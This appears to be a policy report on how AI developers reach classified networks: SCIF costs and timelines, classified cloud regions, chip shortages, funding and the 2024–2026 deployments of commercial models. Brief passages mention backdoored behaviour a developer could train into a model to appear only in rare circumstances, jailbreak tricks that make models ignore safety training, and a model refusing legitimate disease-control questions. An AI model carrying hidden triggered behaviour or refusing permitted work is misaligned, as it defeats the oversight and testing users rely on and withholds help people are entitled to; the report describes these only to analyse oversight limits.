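At $350 per square foot the room would cost $700,000, and at $1,000 it would cost $2 million. Adamo's typical range for this kind of work gives $1.2 million to $1.5 million, so the $700,000 figure looks optimistic. Under the Corps of Engineers' formula, an unshielded SCIF of this size costs about $1 million more than ordinary office space, and a shielded one costs about $1.4 million more. Those figures use 2012 national average prices, and building in San Francisco costs more. The lab should probably budget at least $1.2 million, and more than $2 million if it needs heavy shielding. Servers and any major power or cooling upgrades are extra.

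A developer that spends billions of dollars on computing can easily afford a SCIF, so time is the bigger constraint. In the schedule below, the slow case combines a one-year wait for doors and filters with a seven-month review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The other durations are illustrative.

| Stage | Fast case | Slow case | Can money shorten it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor's paperwork and concept approval | Month 1 | Months 1–3 | No |
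| Risk assessment, design, TEMPEST review and plan approval | Months 2–3 | Months 4–9 | The design work, but not the reviews |
| Waiting for doors and filters | Months 3–6 | Months 10–21 | Yes, by ordering early |
| Construction | Months 4–7 | Months 13–22 | Yes, with overtime and extra shifts |
| Inspection and accreditation | Months 8–9 | Months 23–29 | Only by avoiding mistakes that require a second inspection |

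In the fast case, the lab orders its doors in month 3, while the official is still reviewing the plans. It frames the walls in month 4, runs cables and ducts through them in month 5, and closes and soundproofs them in month 6. In month 7 it hangs the doors and tests the alarms so that the facility is ready for the inspector. In the slow case, the lab waits for approval before ordering anything, and the walls are finished long before the doors arrive. Ordering in month 6 instead would save four months if the design did not change. But officials would still take at least 10 months, however much the lab spent.

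Leading developers now release new frontier models every few months. At one release every four months, the lab would release two models during the fast schedule and seven during the slow one. If it found a worrying ability in a new model and then started building a SCIF to investigate, it would release a newer model before the SCIF was finished. It makes more sense for the lab to build a SCIF as a permanent room for testing a series of models, and to start before it knows what the tests will find.

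### Modular and borrowed rooms

A modular SCIF is a room that a manufacturer builds largely in a factory. Foerschler, an engineer at the construction firm Burns & McDonnell, says trailer-like units need only a prepared pad and a power supply, and are faster to set up than a new building or a retrofit. Adamo finds that modular SCIFs usually cost more than fitting out an existing office. It ranks mobile-home-style units as the cheapest modular type, followed by converted shipping containers. Rooms made of separate panels cost the most, but the owner can take them apart and move them. A modular room shortens construction and perhaps procurement, but not the official reviews.

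The Pentagon's 50 or so planned mobile SCIFs would spare some companies from buying their own room. The Department of War (2026) said they would come with "related information systems" and could go to military bases and business support centers. *Mobile SCIF Network Will Expand Classified Opportunities for Cleared Contractors*, by the lawyers Burkhart, McCarthy and colleagues (2026), notes that companies will still need a facility clearance and that it is unclear whether they will have to pay for access. They could use a "non-possessing" clearance, which lets a company work with classified material at someone else's site but not keep any at its own.

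The same kind of clearance would let an AI lab work in a contractor's SCIF under a co-use agreement. This is probably the quickest option for a short evaluation if the contractor has a suitable room and an authorized computer. The lab would have to bring in its weights, or use a copy already there, and schedule its tests around the contractor's own work.

Developers can also rent SCIF space from commercial landlords. Nooks, a case study in Bryan Construction's *The Importance of Aerospace & Defense, and the Role SCIFs Play*, sells space in shared SCIFs by subscription. Renting avoids the wait for construction and makes it easier to leave when a contract ends. But Area Development cautions that there are few providers, that prices tend to be high and that some agencies do not let contractors rent SCIF space. A developer should check with its sponsor before signing a lease.

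### Laws meant to widen access

Companies have complained for years about access to classified facilities. The Federation of American Scientists' *Shared Classified Commercial Coworking Spaces*, a proposal for a pilot program, cites a survey of more than 800 companies in which 44 percent ranked access to classified environments as the greatest barrier to working with the government. The proposal adds that contracting officers in a hurry often choose firms that already have secure space. Congress had endorsed shared facilities in defense legislation for 2018 and intelligence legislation for 2022, but little measurable progress had followed.

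Some government SCIFs may also have spare space. Federal News Network's *WeWork model for SCIFs could increase small business participation* reports a suggestion that agencies open underused SCIFs to small firms. A 2022 law required the intelligence community's inspector general to report on how agencies use their secure workspaces, according to INSA (2022), an association of intelligence agencies and contractors. That report could help show how much space is available, though not necessarily what it costs.

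In December 2024, Congress gave the Pentagon 180 days to set up a pilot program for shared classified commercial space. The provision, section 874 of that year's defense act, covers both SCIFs and rooms for ordinary Secret work. Its opening clauses, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, name only small businesses and universities. The Federation's draft also included "nontraditional defense contractors", a category that can include large commercial companies. Leaving out that category probably makes the pilot more useful to small firms that test AI models than to the large developers that build them.

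The final version of the next defense act included a measure to speed up SCIF accreditation and industry's access to SCIFs, according to a caucus press release quoted by DefenseScoop. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the act also calls for a strategy on secure-facility "incubators" at selected universities.

A separate House bill, H.R. 6326, has more detailed proposals for saving time. According to Congress Docket, a website that tracks legislation, it would require the Pentagon to produce a plan within 180 days, including policies to let design reviews, construction and computer installation happen at the same time. The Pentagon would also study standard room designs and whether trained military staff could review construction plans in place of the usual officials. These changes address delays that a developer cannot shorten by spending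 more. A standard design for a small server room would be especially useful to AI labs, since each could avoid negotiating over ducts and power filters from scratch.

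## Classified cloud regions, 2013 to 2026

A developer doesn't need to build a server hall if it can rent computers in one the government has already approved. The largest cloud companies run classified cloud regions, which are groups of data centers physically separate from their public ones and approved for classified data. Intelligence agencies have used these regions since 2014 and now run most of their classified AI models there. The chips in these regions therefore limit which models an agency can use or test.

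### From the CIA contract to four providers

In 2013 the CIA awarded Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, a contract worth up to $600 million over ten years. The CIA wanted intelligence agencies to share one cloud instead of each buying and running its own computers. IBM, which had offered a lower price, protested. Government auditors upheld part of its complaint, but a federal court ruled for Amazon that October.

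Amazon then built, in effect, a small copy of its public cloud for the intelligence agencies alone. Amazon says the region, now named Top Secret-East, opened in 2014 and was the first air-gapped commercial cloud approved for classified work. An air-gapped system has no connection to the internet or other outside networks. A Secret region followed in 2017. Amazon later added a second region at each level, far enough from the first that a local disaster should not stop both. The newer of these, Secret-West, opened on October 22, 2025, according to AWS (2025).

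Amazon's competitors took several years to catch up. Microsoft won approval for a Secret cloud in 2019 and opened its Top Secret cloud in 2021. Google's version, approved for both levels in 2024, is hardware and software that customers can install in their own buildings. Oracle also runs isolated regions. In 2020 the CIA divided its next cloud contract among Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Oracle and IBM.

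In 2019 the Pentagon chose Microsoft for a single cloud contract worth up to $10 billion. Amazon sued, and the Pentagon canceled the project in 2021. In December 2022 it signed the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability contract with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle instead. The four companies compete for individual orders at every classification level, worth up to $9 billion in total.

### How a region is isolated and staffed

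A classified region has its own halls, servers and network. heise online's *Amazon Invests $50 Billion in AI Infrastructure for US Agencies* describes Amazon's government regions as physically and logically separate from its commercial cloud. Logical separation means the region also has its own copy of the software that creates accounts, checks passwords and starts servers, because a region that relied on a public data center to check passwords would not be isolated.

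Users connect from classified government networks or over dedicated lines from their own secure sites. Encryption protects the data in transit. An analyst at a Secret terminal might see a web page much like the one an ordinary Amazon cloud customer sees, but no computer on the internet can reach it.

The people who run a classified region need clearances at its level, and Top Secret regions usually require access to SCI as well. The engineer who wrote a failing program can log in and look at it in a public region, but may not have the clearance to do so in a classified one. A cleared operator then has to describe the problem without revealing anything classified and carry out the engineer's instructions.

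Microsoft used a similar arrangement for Pentagon cloud systems that held sensitive but unclassified data. Engineers in China helped maintain the systems, and "digital escorts" in the United States entered their commands. Some escorts lacked the skill to judge the commands. Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for this work in July 2025, after the news organization ProPublica reported on it.

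### Getting software in

A classified region cannot download updates. The provider's engineers typically build and test each update on unclassified computers, scan it for malicious code and sign it digitally. They then move it across on physical media or through a data diode, a device whose hardware can send data in only one direction. On the classified side, staff check the signature, scan the files again, install the update on test servers and then release it to customers. Providers still describe a region as air-gapped if it receives data through a diode.

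The scans and approvals needed to move a model into a classified region take much longer than copying the data. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up about a terabyte, which a ten-gigabit link can carry in less than 15 minutes. Moving anything back out is harder, because someone has to confirm that it contains no classified information. Even an error log may include part of a classified prompt, so a developer whose model crashes in the region might get a short written description of the fault instead of the log that its engineers would normally use.

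New services reach classified regions late for several other reasons. A cloud service usually depends on dozens of others, and engineers must either move any that are missing or rewrite the service to work without them. The government must approve each addition. Classified regions also have far fewer customers to share the cost, so providers tend to start with the services that agencies request most. AWS opened its software marketplace in the Secret region with 170 products from 30 outside vendors, while the public version offers many thousands.

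An ordinary program can usually run on servers already in the region, but a new AI model may need chips the region does not have.

### What a system authorization requires

A region's approval does not cover whatever a customer installs there. Each customer still needs its own system authorization.

The requirements come from a catalog that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes as Special Publication 800-53. It contains more than 1,000 security measures, called controls, covering subjects such as user accounts, audit logs, backups and doors. No system needs all of them, and an instruction called CNSSI 1253 sets out which ones to choose for national security systems.

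Under CNSSI 1253, an agency gives separate ratings of low, moderate or high to the harm that would result from information leaking, from someone altering it, and from the system being unavailable. Each of the 27 possible combinations has its own starting list of controls. For ordinary federal systems, the highest of the three ratings applies to everything. Separate ratings could save an AI developer money. A leak from a model-testing system might be very damaging, but an outage of a day or two would only delay the test, so the developer could ask for a low availability rating and avoid paying for a duplicate set of servers. A further set of controls, called an overlay, applies to systems that hold classified information.

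The customer writes a security plan that explains how it meets each control. An assessor tests the controls, and an authorizing official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The customer must then keep monitoring the system and report significant changes.

The Pentagon simplifies this process for clouds by sorting them into impact levels. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs many of the Pentagon's networks, examines a provider's cloud and grants it a provisional authorization at one of these levels.

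| Impact level | Data it covers |
|---|---|
| 2 | Public and other low-sensitivity unclassified information |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, such as export-controlled drawings |
| 5 | More sensitive controlled information and unclassified national security systems |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret |
| 7 | No published definition appears to exist |

The Pentagon merged Impact Levels 1 and 3 into the levels above them in 2015. The public *Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide* defines the remaining levels, the highest of which is Level 6. In May 2026, the Pentagon used the term "Impact Level 7" (IL7) when it announced agreements to put commercial AI on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* states that IL6 covers data up to Secret, but says only that IL7 supports "highly restricted data". People often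 take IL7 to mean Top Secret. A developer with an IL7 contract would still need its sponsor to specify the classification level and any special categories, because these determine which rooms and staff it can use.

Intelligence agencies authorize their systems under a different rule, Intelligence Community Directive 503. AWS has approval for its Secret region under both IL6 and this directive, so military and intelligence customers can build on it.

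The main benefit for a customer is inheriting the provider's security controls. In its security plan, the customer can cite the provider's existing approval for guarding the building, destroying old drives and handling power failures. The provider also keeps customers' data separate on shared equipment. Without a cloud provider, the customer would have to supply all of this itself and prove it to an assessor.

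The customer must still prove that everything it adds is safe. For an AI developer, this includes user accounts, logs, the terminals in its own office and the software that runs the model, which can contain hundreds of open-source packages. The official would probably ask who can copy the weights and whether the system keeps prompts after a session ends. A model that writes and runs its own code is harder to describe in a security plan than one that only answers questions, because the developer has to show which other systems the code could reach and what would stop it from reaching others.

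### Renting space in the Secret region

Government agencies and contractors working on government systems were the main users of these regions for over a decade. A contractor that wanted to process classified data on its own system generally had to buy servers and put them in an approved room.

Amazon launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry on June 30, 2026, after what MeriTalk describes as several years of work with DISA and DCSA. The service is open to cleared contractors, federally funded research centers and university research centers under DCSA's oversight. Each organization gets its own section of the region. According to Amazon, the service has a provisional authorization at IL6 and uses the same DCSA rules that contractors follow for classified systems on their own premises.

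Amazon launched the service in Secret-East. Secret-West has been open since 2025, but the launch announcement does not list it for contractors' own systems. A developer in California would therefore have to connect to data centers on the other side of the country, though the distance should matter little for most model tests.

The first customer was Northrop Grumman. Amazon says that it can set up new classified environments in days, and that Northrop's initial project would otherwise have taken months of hardware purchases. The estimate of days covers only provisioning the computers. A company with no approvals would also need DCSA approval and a private network line, and Amazon guides each customer through both.

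The developer with the Secret finding about chemical weapons could use this service to test variations of the question. It would run the model in the region and keep only terminals and network equipment in its own secure space, which could save a lot of equipment and some time. It would still need a sponsor and all four government approvals.

The service is also approved only up to Secret. If the finding were Top Secret, the developer would need space in a different region, probably through its sponsoring agency. Secret information that is also SCI would be subject to the intelligence agencies' rules as well, so the developer could not assume that DCSA approval was enough.

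Amazon sells its own AI models, so competing developers may also worry about putting their weights, perhaps their most valuable asset, in an Amazon data center. Encryption and contract terms can reduce the risk. A developer that already offers its models through Amazon's public cloud may not be very concerned, but one that has avoided Amazon might prefer its own servers.

Amazon is offering up to $20 million in credits over three years to help organizations move to the service. That is a small sum for defense contractors and research centers to share, though it could pay for quite a few short model tests. Intelligence agencies can receive up to $1 billion in separate credits through October 2030 if they move qualifying work to Amazon.

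### A cloud for nuclear secrets

The Secret region's ordinary approvals do not cover Restricted Data, the category for nuclear weapons information. On the same day as Amazon's launch, the Energy Department's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the nuclear stockpile, announced a cloud for data that is both Secret and Restricted. The agency built it with AWS and calls it the first cloud environment with an enterprise authorization for such data (NNSA 2026). The authorization should let the agency's laboratories and factories share tools without each getting its own approval for the underlying cloud.

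The agency plans to use the cloud for engineering design, simulation and data analysis. The cloud will also host the agency's first projects under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to apply AI to science.

This could eventually make nuclear-related tests of AI models easier. Specialists at different laboratories could prepare test questions and score the answers in one shared system instead of carrying material between sites. But NNSA describes the cloud as a service for its design and production agencies, so an AI company would have to work with one of them and get access to Restricted Data for its staff.

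### CoreWeave and Leidos

CoreWeave, a smaller cloud company that rents large numbers of AI chips to leading developers, is trying to enter the market. On July 30, 2026, it announced a plan with the defense contractor Leidos to run CoreWeave's platform in data centers accredited as SCIFs.

CoreWeave would supply the computing, storage and networking. Leidos would help with accreditation, connect the platform to agencies' systems and deal with customers. According to *Leidos, CoreWeave Team Up on Secure AI for National Security* (Edwards, 2026), the services would include training, fine-tuning, evaluation and everyday use of models. The companies also plan cyber ranges, which are mock networks where testers can watch an AI system attack or defend computers.

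Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, writes that the constraint is "not chips but clearance". This seems right for CoreWeave, which already has access to the chips and knows how to cool them. Agencies, by contrast, have approved buildings and cleared staff but not enough of the newest chips. Constantin also points out that CoreWeave has a business reason to seek government work, since a few giant customers provide much of its revenue.

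The combination could therefore be useful, but the companies have only announced plans for the data center, and they still have to fit the cooling and power for an AI server hall into a SCIF.

### The shortage of new chips

In May 2026 the White House approved a secret request for $9 billion to buy computing capacity for the intelligence agencies. *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, attributes the news to current and former officials. The White House refused to discuss the agencies' computing shortage and criticized the leak, but did not deny the request. The sum matches the ceiling of the Pentagon's 2022 cloud contract, but the two are separate.

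The shortage concerns Nvidia's Grace Blackwell "superchip". It combines one general-purpose processor, Grace, with two Blackwell graphics processors (GPUs), which do most of the computation when running an AI model. Nvidia's best-known version puts 36 superchips in a single rack and connects their 72 GPUs so closely that they can work almost as one. A very large model can then spread its weights across all of them without long waits for data to move between chips.

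The GPUs have to sit close together because the copper cables connecting them work at high speeds only over short distances. As a result, one rack uses about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average consumption of 100 American homes. Many older data centers were designed for racks that use a tenth as much. Fans cannot remove 120 kilowatts of heat from such a small space, so liquid has to flow through metal plates attached to the chips.

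An agency therefore cannot just replace its old servers with new ones. The data center needs larger transformers and power cables, as well as pumps, pipes and equipment to release heat outdoors. It may also need a stronger floor, since a full rack weighs about 3,000 pounds. In a classified building, cleared or supervised workers must install all this, and the changes may require re-accreditation. Providers also cannot quickly convert a commercial data center to classified use, even if it already has the right chips.

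The shortage kept the CIA, the NSA and other agencies on classified clouds from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT, which officials said required Grace Blackwell chips. That may slightly overstate the need, since engineers can often run a model on older chips by splitting it across more of them and accepting slower answers. But OpenAI would have to adapt and support a special version for a few customers, and that version might not behave exactly like the product the agencies wanted to test. The NSA also lacked a contract with OpenAI, so new chips alone would not have given it access.

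Anthropic's Mythos model ran more efficiently on the new chips but could also use the previous generation. This was one reason the White House let the NSA continue using it during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

Agencies could also run newer models on unclassified networks. That works for public information, but former intelligence officials warned that it could expose secrets. A question can be revealing even without a classified document attached. If an analyst asks about one obscure factory in Iran every day for a week, anyone who sees the questions can guess what the agency is watching.

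### What the money would buy

While Congress considered the $9 billion, the administration was moving $800 million from other purposes to buy computing capacity sooner. Neither figure came with a number of chips, but Amazon's expansion plan allows a rough estimate.

In November 2025 Amazon announced that it would spend up to $50 billion on AI and supercomputing for US government customers. It expects to add nearly 1.3 gigawatts of capacity and planned to break ground in 2026. At that rate a gigawatt costs about $38 billion, so the $9 billion would pay for around 230 megawatts, enough for perhaps 1,500 Grace Blackwell racks with more than 100,000 GPUs. The $800 million would pay for about 20 megawatts and 10,000 GPUs. The real numbers could be quite different, because the agencies might rent capacity instead of buying it, and Amazon's plan includes its own Trainium chips as well as Nvidia's.

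Even the smaller sum is far more than an agency needs to test one model, including running several copies at once for a serious evaluation. The billions are for giving thousands of analysts daily access and for searching huge collections of intercepted messages. If officials cared most about testing, they could put a few liquid-cooled racks in one accredited hall long before they finished upgrading the whole cloud, but they would have difficulty agreeing on who got to use them.

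Amazon's program is larger than the agencies' request, but it is hard to tell how much it will help them. The 1.3 gigawatts cover the Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, Amazon's region for sensitive unclassified work, and Amazon has not published how it will divide the capacity among them. It gave a date for breaking ground but none for completion. Amazon also said it would spend "up to" the stated amount, so it can spend less if agencies do not buy enough. The shortage arose partly because agencies had not budgeted for suitable facilities in earlier years, so Amazon has some reason to wait for firm orders.

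### Where the funding stood in late 2026

On June 24, 2026, the White House asked Congress for $87.6 billion in emergency funding, mainly to pay for the war with Iran. The Office of Management and Budget's *Letter to the Honorable Mike Johnson* (2026) allots $67.1 billion of this to the Pentagon, including $12.1 billion for "other classified programs" and $5.1 billion for "cybersecurity and autonomy". The letter does not mention AI chips. The money for the intelligence agencies could still be in the Pentagon's share, since the defense budget has long included much of their funding.

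The Department of War's *FY26 Supplemental Written Statement* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's July testimony to the Senate, groups the same request differently. It lists "advanced computing" with drones, satellites and cyber defenses in an $11.6 billion item. That is almost exactly the sum of three lines in the June letter: $5.1 billion for cybersecurity and autonomy, $4 billion for tracking targets from space and a space data network, and $2.4 billion for drones. If the two lists correspond, the advanced computing money probably comes out of the $5.1 billion line, which is too small to hold the whole $9 billion, although the classified line is large enough. This is only an inference, and the administration may have planned to seek some of the money elsewhere.

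The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 Supplemental Budget Request* (2026) found too little detail in the request to tell whether it duplicated items in the next year's budget. Several House members reportedly asked for more information at a closed hearing on July 1. Lackey (2026), who works for a company that sells AI software, complained in *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem* that the request had no dedicated money for such software.

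In a separate and larger proposal, the AI Arsenal initiative, the Pentagon requested $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to build secure data centers and buy government-owned AI supercomputers (Edwards 2026, *Pentagon Seeks Nearly $30B for AI Supercomputing Modernization*). The Pentagon also wants to centralize supercomputing for all the armed services, according to DefenseScoop. Owning the machines would make agencies less dependent on cloud companies' construction plans, but the government would have to find staff to run them.

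That proposal is also in doubt. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon wanted Congress to fund some of its AI priorities through reconciliation, a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass certain bills by a simple majority. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, Mike Rogers, said the planned $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen". Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026) also quotes him as saying any smaller bill would have to deal with the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had left in the defense budget.

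Senate appropriators proposed moving nearly $69 billion of the reconciliation requests into the regular defense bill. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* covers the intelligence agencies as well as the Pentagon, so it could fund their chips in its classified part. Its published priorities include munitions, missile defense and drones, and it is unclear how much of the $69 billion, if any, would go to AI computing. The bill was still a proposal in late November, and as of early December 2026 there was no public sign that Congress had approved the $9 billion.

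Officials expected a significant delay before Amazon and other providers could build classified data centers for Grace Blackwell, even with immediate approval. If funding arrived in early 2027 and construction took 18 to 24 months, Bryan Construction's figure for a new secure building, a new hall would be ready for inspection in the second half of 2028 or early 2029. Nvidia typically releases a new chip every year, so Blackwell would be about three generations old by then. Halls that Amazon has already started could open sooner, and agencies could fill later halls with newer chips if the power and cooling designs allow it.

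## Commercial models on classified networks, 2024 to 2026

Since 2024, agencies have run commercial language models, though not always the newest versions, on the chips already in their classified clouds instead of waiting for the new halls. Usually the developer provided the weights, and another organization provided the accredited building, the servers and the cleared operators. A young AI company could therefore get its model onto a classified network without building a SCIF, but it could no longer see what the model was doing.

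### The first deployments

In May 2024 Microsoft put GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, into a Top Secret cloud for US intelligence agencies. Fortune (2024) attributed the news to William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, who said the environment was cut off from the internet. Up to 10,000 people could in theory use it, according to the University of Maryland's *CIA Adopts Microsoft's Generative AI Model for Sensitive Data Analysis*. When the service went live, the model was running but still had to go through testing and accreditation before agencies could use it widely.

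OpenAI probably did not need its own secure site for its models to run on classified networks, because Microsoft already had rights to the models, owned the cloud and employed cleared staff.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, entered classified networks in late 2024 through two partners. Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to the military and intelligence agencies, ran the software platform, and Amazon ran the cloud underneath (German, *These startups are racing to make AI safe*, 2026). In February 2026, Claude was still the only model on the military's classified systems, according to Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026). The Axios article probably leaves out Microsoft's GPT-4 because that model served intelligence agencies.

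Since March 2025 the Pentagon has also used Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic built for national security customers. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the usage policy for Pentagon work came to allow offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. Such customers want their own version because the ordinary commercial model can refuse their questions. In 2025 it refused some questions from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, presumably because questions about dangerous diseases can look like the start of a weapons project.

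Anthropic listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses. In Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, former Pentagon official Lauren Kahn said the military used Claude more like a chatbot than an autonomous system. She said it ran on top of existing software and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon.

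The third arrangement used a government-owned computer instead of a commercial cloud. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that, with Microsoft's help, it would put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Researchers at Los Alamos and two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, were to share the model on a classified network. Venado uses Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips, the generation before Grace Blackwell. A developer that would not leave its weights in a competitor's data center might be more willing to put them on a government machine.

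### How the weights get in

Anthropic sued the Pentagon in March 2026. The lawsuit produced the most detailed public account of how a model reaches an isolated network, because the Pentagon did not rebut the company's technical evidence.

The developer first freezes one version of the model. It packages the weights with the program that runs them, the settings and any filters that ship with the model, then signs the files so the recipient can detect changes. None of this is classified, and ordinary staff can do it in an ordinary office.

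The cloud provider or contractor then moves the files into the classified region in the same way as other software. Malware scanners can inspect the program, but they are of little use on the weights, which are a trillion numbers with no readable instructions. An engineer cannot tell from them how the model will answer a question about a Chinese radar, so someone has to ask the model and check its answer.

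On the classified network, operators load the weights onto GPUs and run prompts with known answers to check that the model behaves as it did outside, since different chips or software libraries can change its answers slightly. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then test the model. According to the district court, the evaluators use prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with earlier and human baselines. Anthropic does not perform or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests.

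An authorizing official must also approve the system around the model, and a partner helps most with this step. A model added to an approved platform such as Palantir's is a new component in a system the official already knows. A developer that brought its own platform would have to write a security plan for the whole platform.

The model still contains none of the agency's classified information, which is usually supplied through retrieval. The software searches a separate library of classified documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt along with the user's question. German gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system finds recent reports in the Iraq library, and the model writes an answer from them. If the analyst asks about Chinese weapons, the search finds nothing because that library has no documents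 about them. Many of these systems delete the question and answer when the session ends. The model's weights never change, so the same copy can serve people with access to different documents.

Updating a deployed Claude model means repeating most of the process. Anthropic has to train a new model, and the hosts have to bring it in, test it and replace the old one completely. Engineers can change the instructions or the document library around the model without touching the weights.

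### Who holds the weights, and whose SCIF it is

When a commercial model runs on a classified network, the host holds the working copy. Microsoft was the host for GPT-4, Amazon and Palantir were the hosts for Claude, and a government laboratory is the host for the model on the Venado supercomputer. The developer keeps its own copy outside the network and relies on contract terms to stop the host from using the working copy for anything else.

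A developer does not need a SCIF to hand over unclassified weights, because doing so does not by itself give it access to classified information. An engineer who helps fix the model may have to read a classified prompt that made it fail, which requires a clearance at the right level, a need to know and an approved room. The room can belong to the agency, the cloud company or a contractor such as Palantir. A developer whose employees always work in other organizations' rooms can manage with a non-possessing facility clearance.

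Anthropic obtained a Top Secret facility clearance from DCSA after a vetting process that took 18 months, according to the court's order. It would still need an approved room to store or study classified test results in its own offices.

### What the developer can no longer see

Anthropic protects Claude on its public service by training the model to behave well, running safeguards that can detect harmful use and sometimes step in, and requiring customers to agree to a usage policy. Only the training works equally well on an isolated network.

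Claude Gov has a limited monitoring tool that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic cannot see the prompts or the scores, and the tool cannot block anything. In practice, Anthropic therefore relies on the customer to follow the usage policy. If an officer used the model to compile files on American protesters, Anthropic would find out only if somebody with access reported it, and that person might be breaking the law by doing so.

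The other big loss is the developer's ability to fix problems quickly. If someone publishes a trick that makes a model ignore its safety training, the developer of a public service can adjust its filters the same afternoon and search its logs for people who have already used the trick. On a classified network, the developer has to send a new filter through the transfer process or ask the operators to change the instructions given to the model. Only the operators can search the logs, if they have kept any.

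Ordinary faults are also harder to fix on classified networks. When the model refused the disease-control agency's questions, Anthropic found out and worked with its partners on a solution. A classified customer would first have to notice the pattern of refusals, then describe it without revealing the questions. Many would probably rephrase the question or give up on the tool without telling the developer.

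Isolation benefits the customer by keeping the model as it was when it passed its tests. Pentagon officials had argued that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic replied that it had no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported, and the Pentagon later backed away from the argument. But the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court that heard a second case, had asked about Anthropic's influence both before and after delivery. Anthropic has a great deal of influence before delivery because it trains the model. A developer, or a spy on its staff, could train in a behavior that appears only in rare circumstances, and the tests might miss it. An air gap does not reduce this risk, which the government conceded was no greater for Claude than for any other "black box" model.

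Cleared engineers can restore part of what the developer loses. Under its agreement of February 27, 2026, OpenAI planned to send cleared engineers to work with the Pentagon and to keep cleared safety researchers involved. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) also says the company will run and update its own safety filters and independently verify that nobody crosses its red lines on surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated decisions.

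If it works as described, this arrangement puts OpenAI in a much stronger position than Anthropic. The filters would still have to enter the network through the same controlled path as everything else, and only cleared people could read what they flagged. OpenAI has not published how quickly it can update the filters or how much of the traffic its staff may see. A few engineers can investigate a strange answer, help a frustrated user and write an unclassified description of a fault for colleagues outside, but they cannot read millions of prompts, and the customer decides what they may look at.

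### The agreements of May 1, 2026

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, and added Oracle a few hours later. The eight companies were to put AI on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7, the labels for Secret and more highly classified environments. They accepted "lawful operational use", which gives the military more freedom than Anthropic had been willing to allow.

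Of the eight companies, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX (which owns the developer of the Grok models) supply models whose weights they keep private, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle mainly supply cloud services. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, also mentioned a new effort with open-source models, which probably refers to Nvidia and Reflection, a startup Nvidia backs. Once a model's weights are public, the Pentagon can copy them onto its classified networks without the developer's help, and the developer cannot take them back.

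The announcement did not make clear how much of this was ready. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described the companies' AI as approved for both levels, but a Pentagon spokesperson told the publication some companies were already on contract while others were still settling the details. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* could not establish which companies had full authorization. The Pentagon gave no dates or prices. A signed agreement of this kind gives a company a sponsor and a customer, but an official still has to authorize each system.

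The Pentagon also wants to extend GenAI.mil, its own AI platform, to classified work. The platform opened in December 2025 for unclassified material, and more than 1.3 million people had used it by May 2026. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department planned versions at both classified impact levels.

A model on a government network may also do less than the public version. One official who pays for Claude at home complained in September that work that took 20 minutes there took four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil could not connect to the official's inbox, offered no programming interface and did not let the official build agents. The Pentagon says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform, so the limits may depend on the user. On an isolated network, each connection to another system, such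 as an inbox, would need its own approval.

### From 18 months to three

According to a Reuters report on the May agreements, carried by KSL as *Pentagon reaches agreements with top AI companies, but not Anthropic*, newer AI companies said the military had cut the time needed to bring them onto Secret and Top Secret networks from 18 months or longer to less than three months. The report does not name the companies, and the Pentagon itself does not appear to have published the figure.

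It is also unclear what became shorter. Bringing in a company can involve a facility clearance, staff clearances, a contract, tests of the model and a system authorization. Anthropic's vetting for a facility clearance took 18 months, the same as the old figure, which may be a coincidence. A company that relies on a partner's platform might skip several of these steps or finish them later, which would shorten the wait without making any approval faster.

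The Pentagon had already begun work on one of the steps. In April 2025 its acting chief information officer, Katie Arrington, announced a fast track that would use AI tools to approve software for military networks, a process that Waterman (2025) reported was taking months or years. The fast track could account for some of the improvement, though nobody has publicly connected the two. So the three months are best read as the total wait that a few startups experienced or expected, at a time when the Pentagon badly wanted alternatives to Claude.

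Actual launches give the claim some support. OpenAI reached its agreement at the end of February 2026, and by September 10 people were using ChatGPT on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and helping to choose targets, so the launch took about six and a half months at most. But OpenAI was not new to classified networks, since its models had been in Microsoft's Top Secret cloud since 2024.

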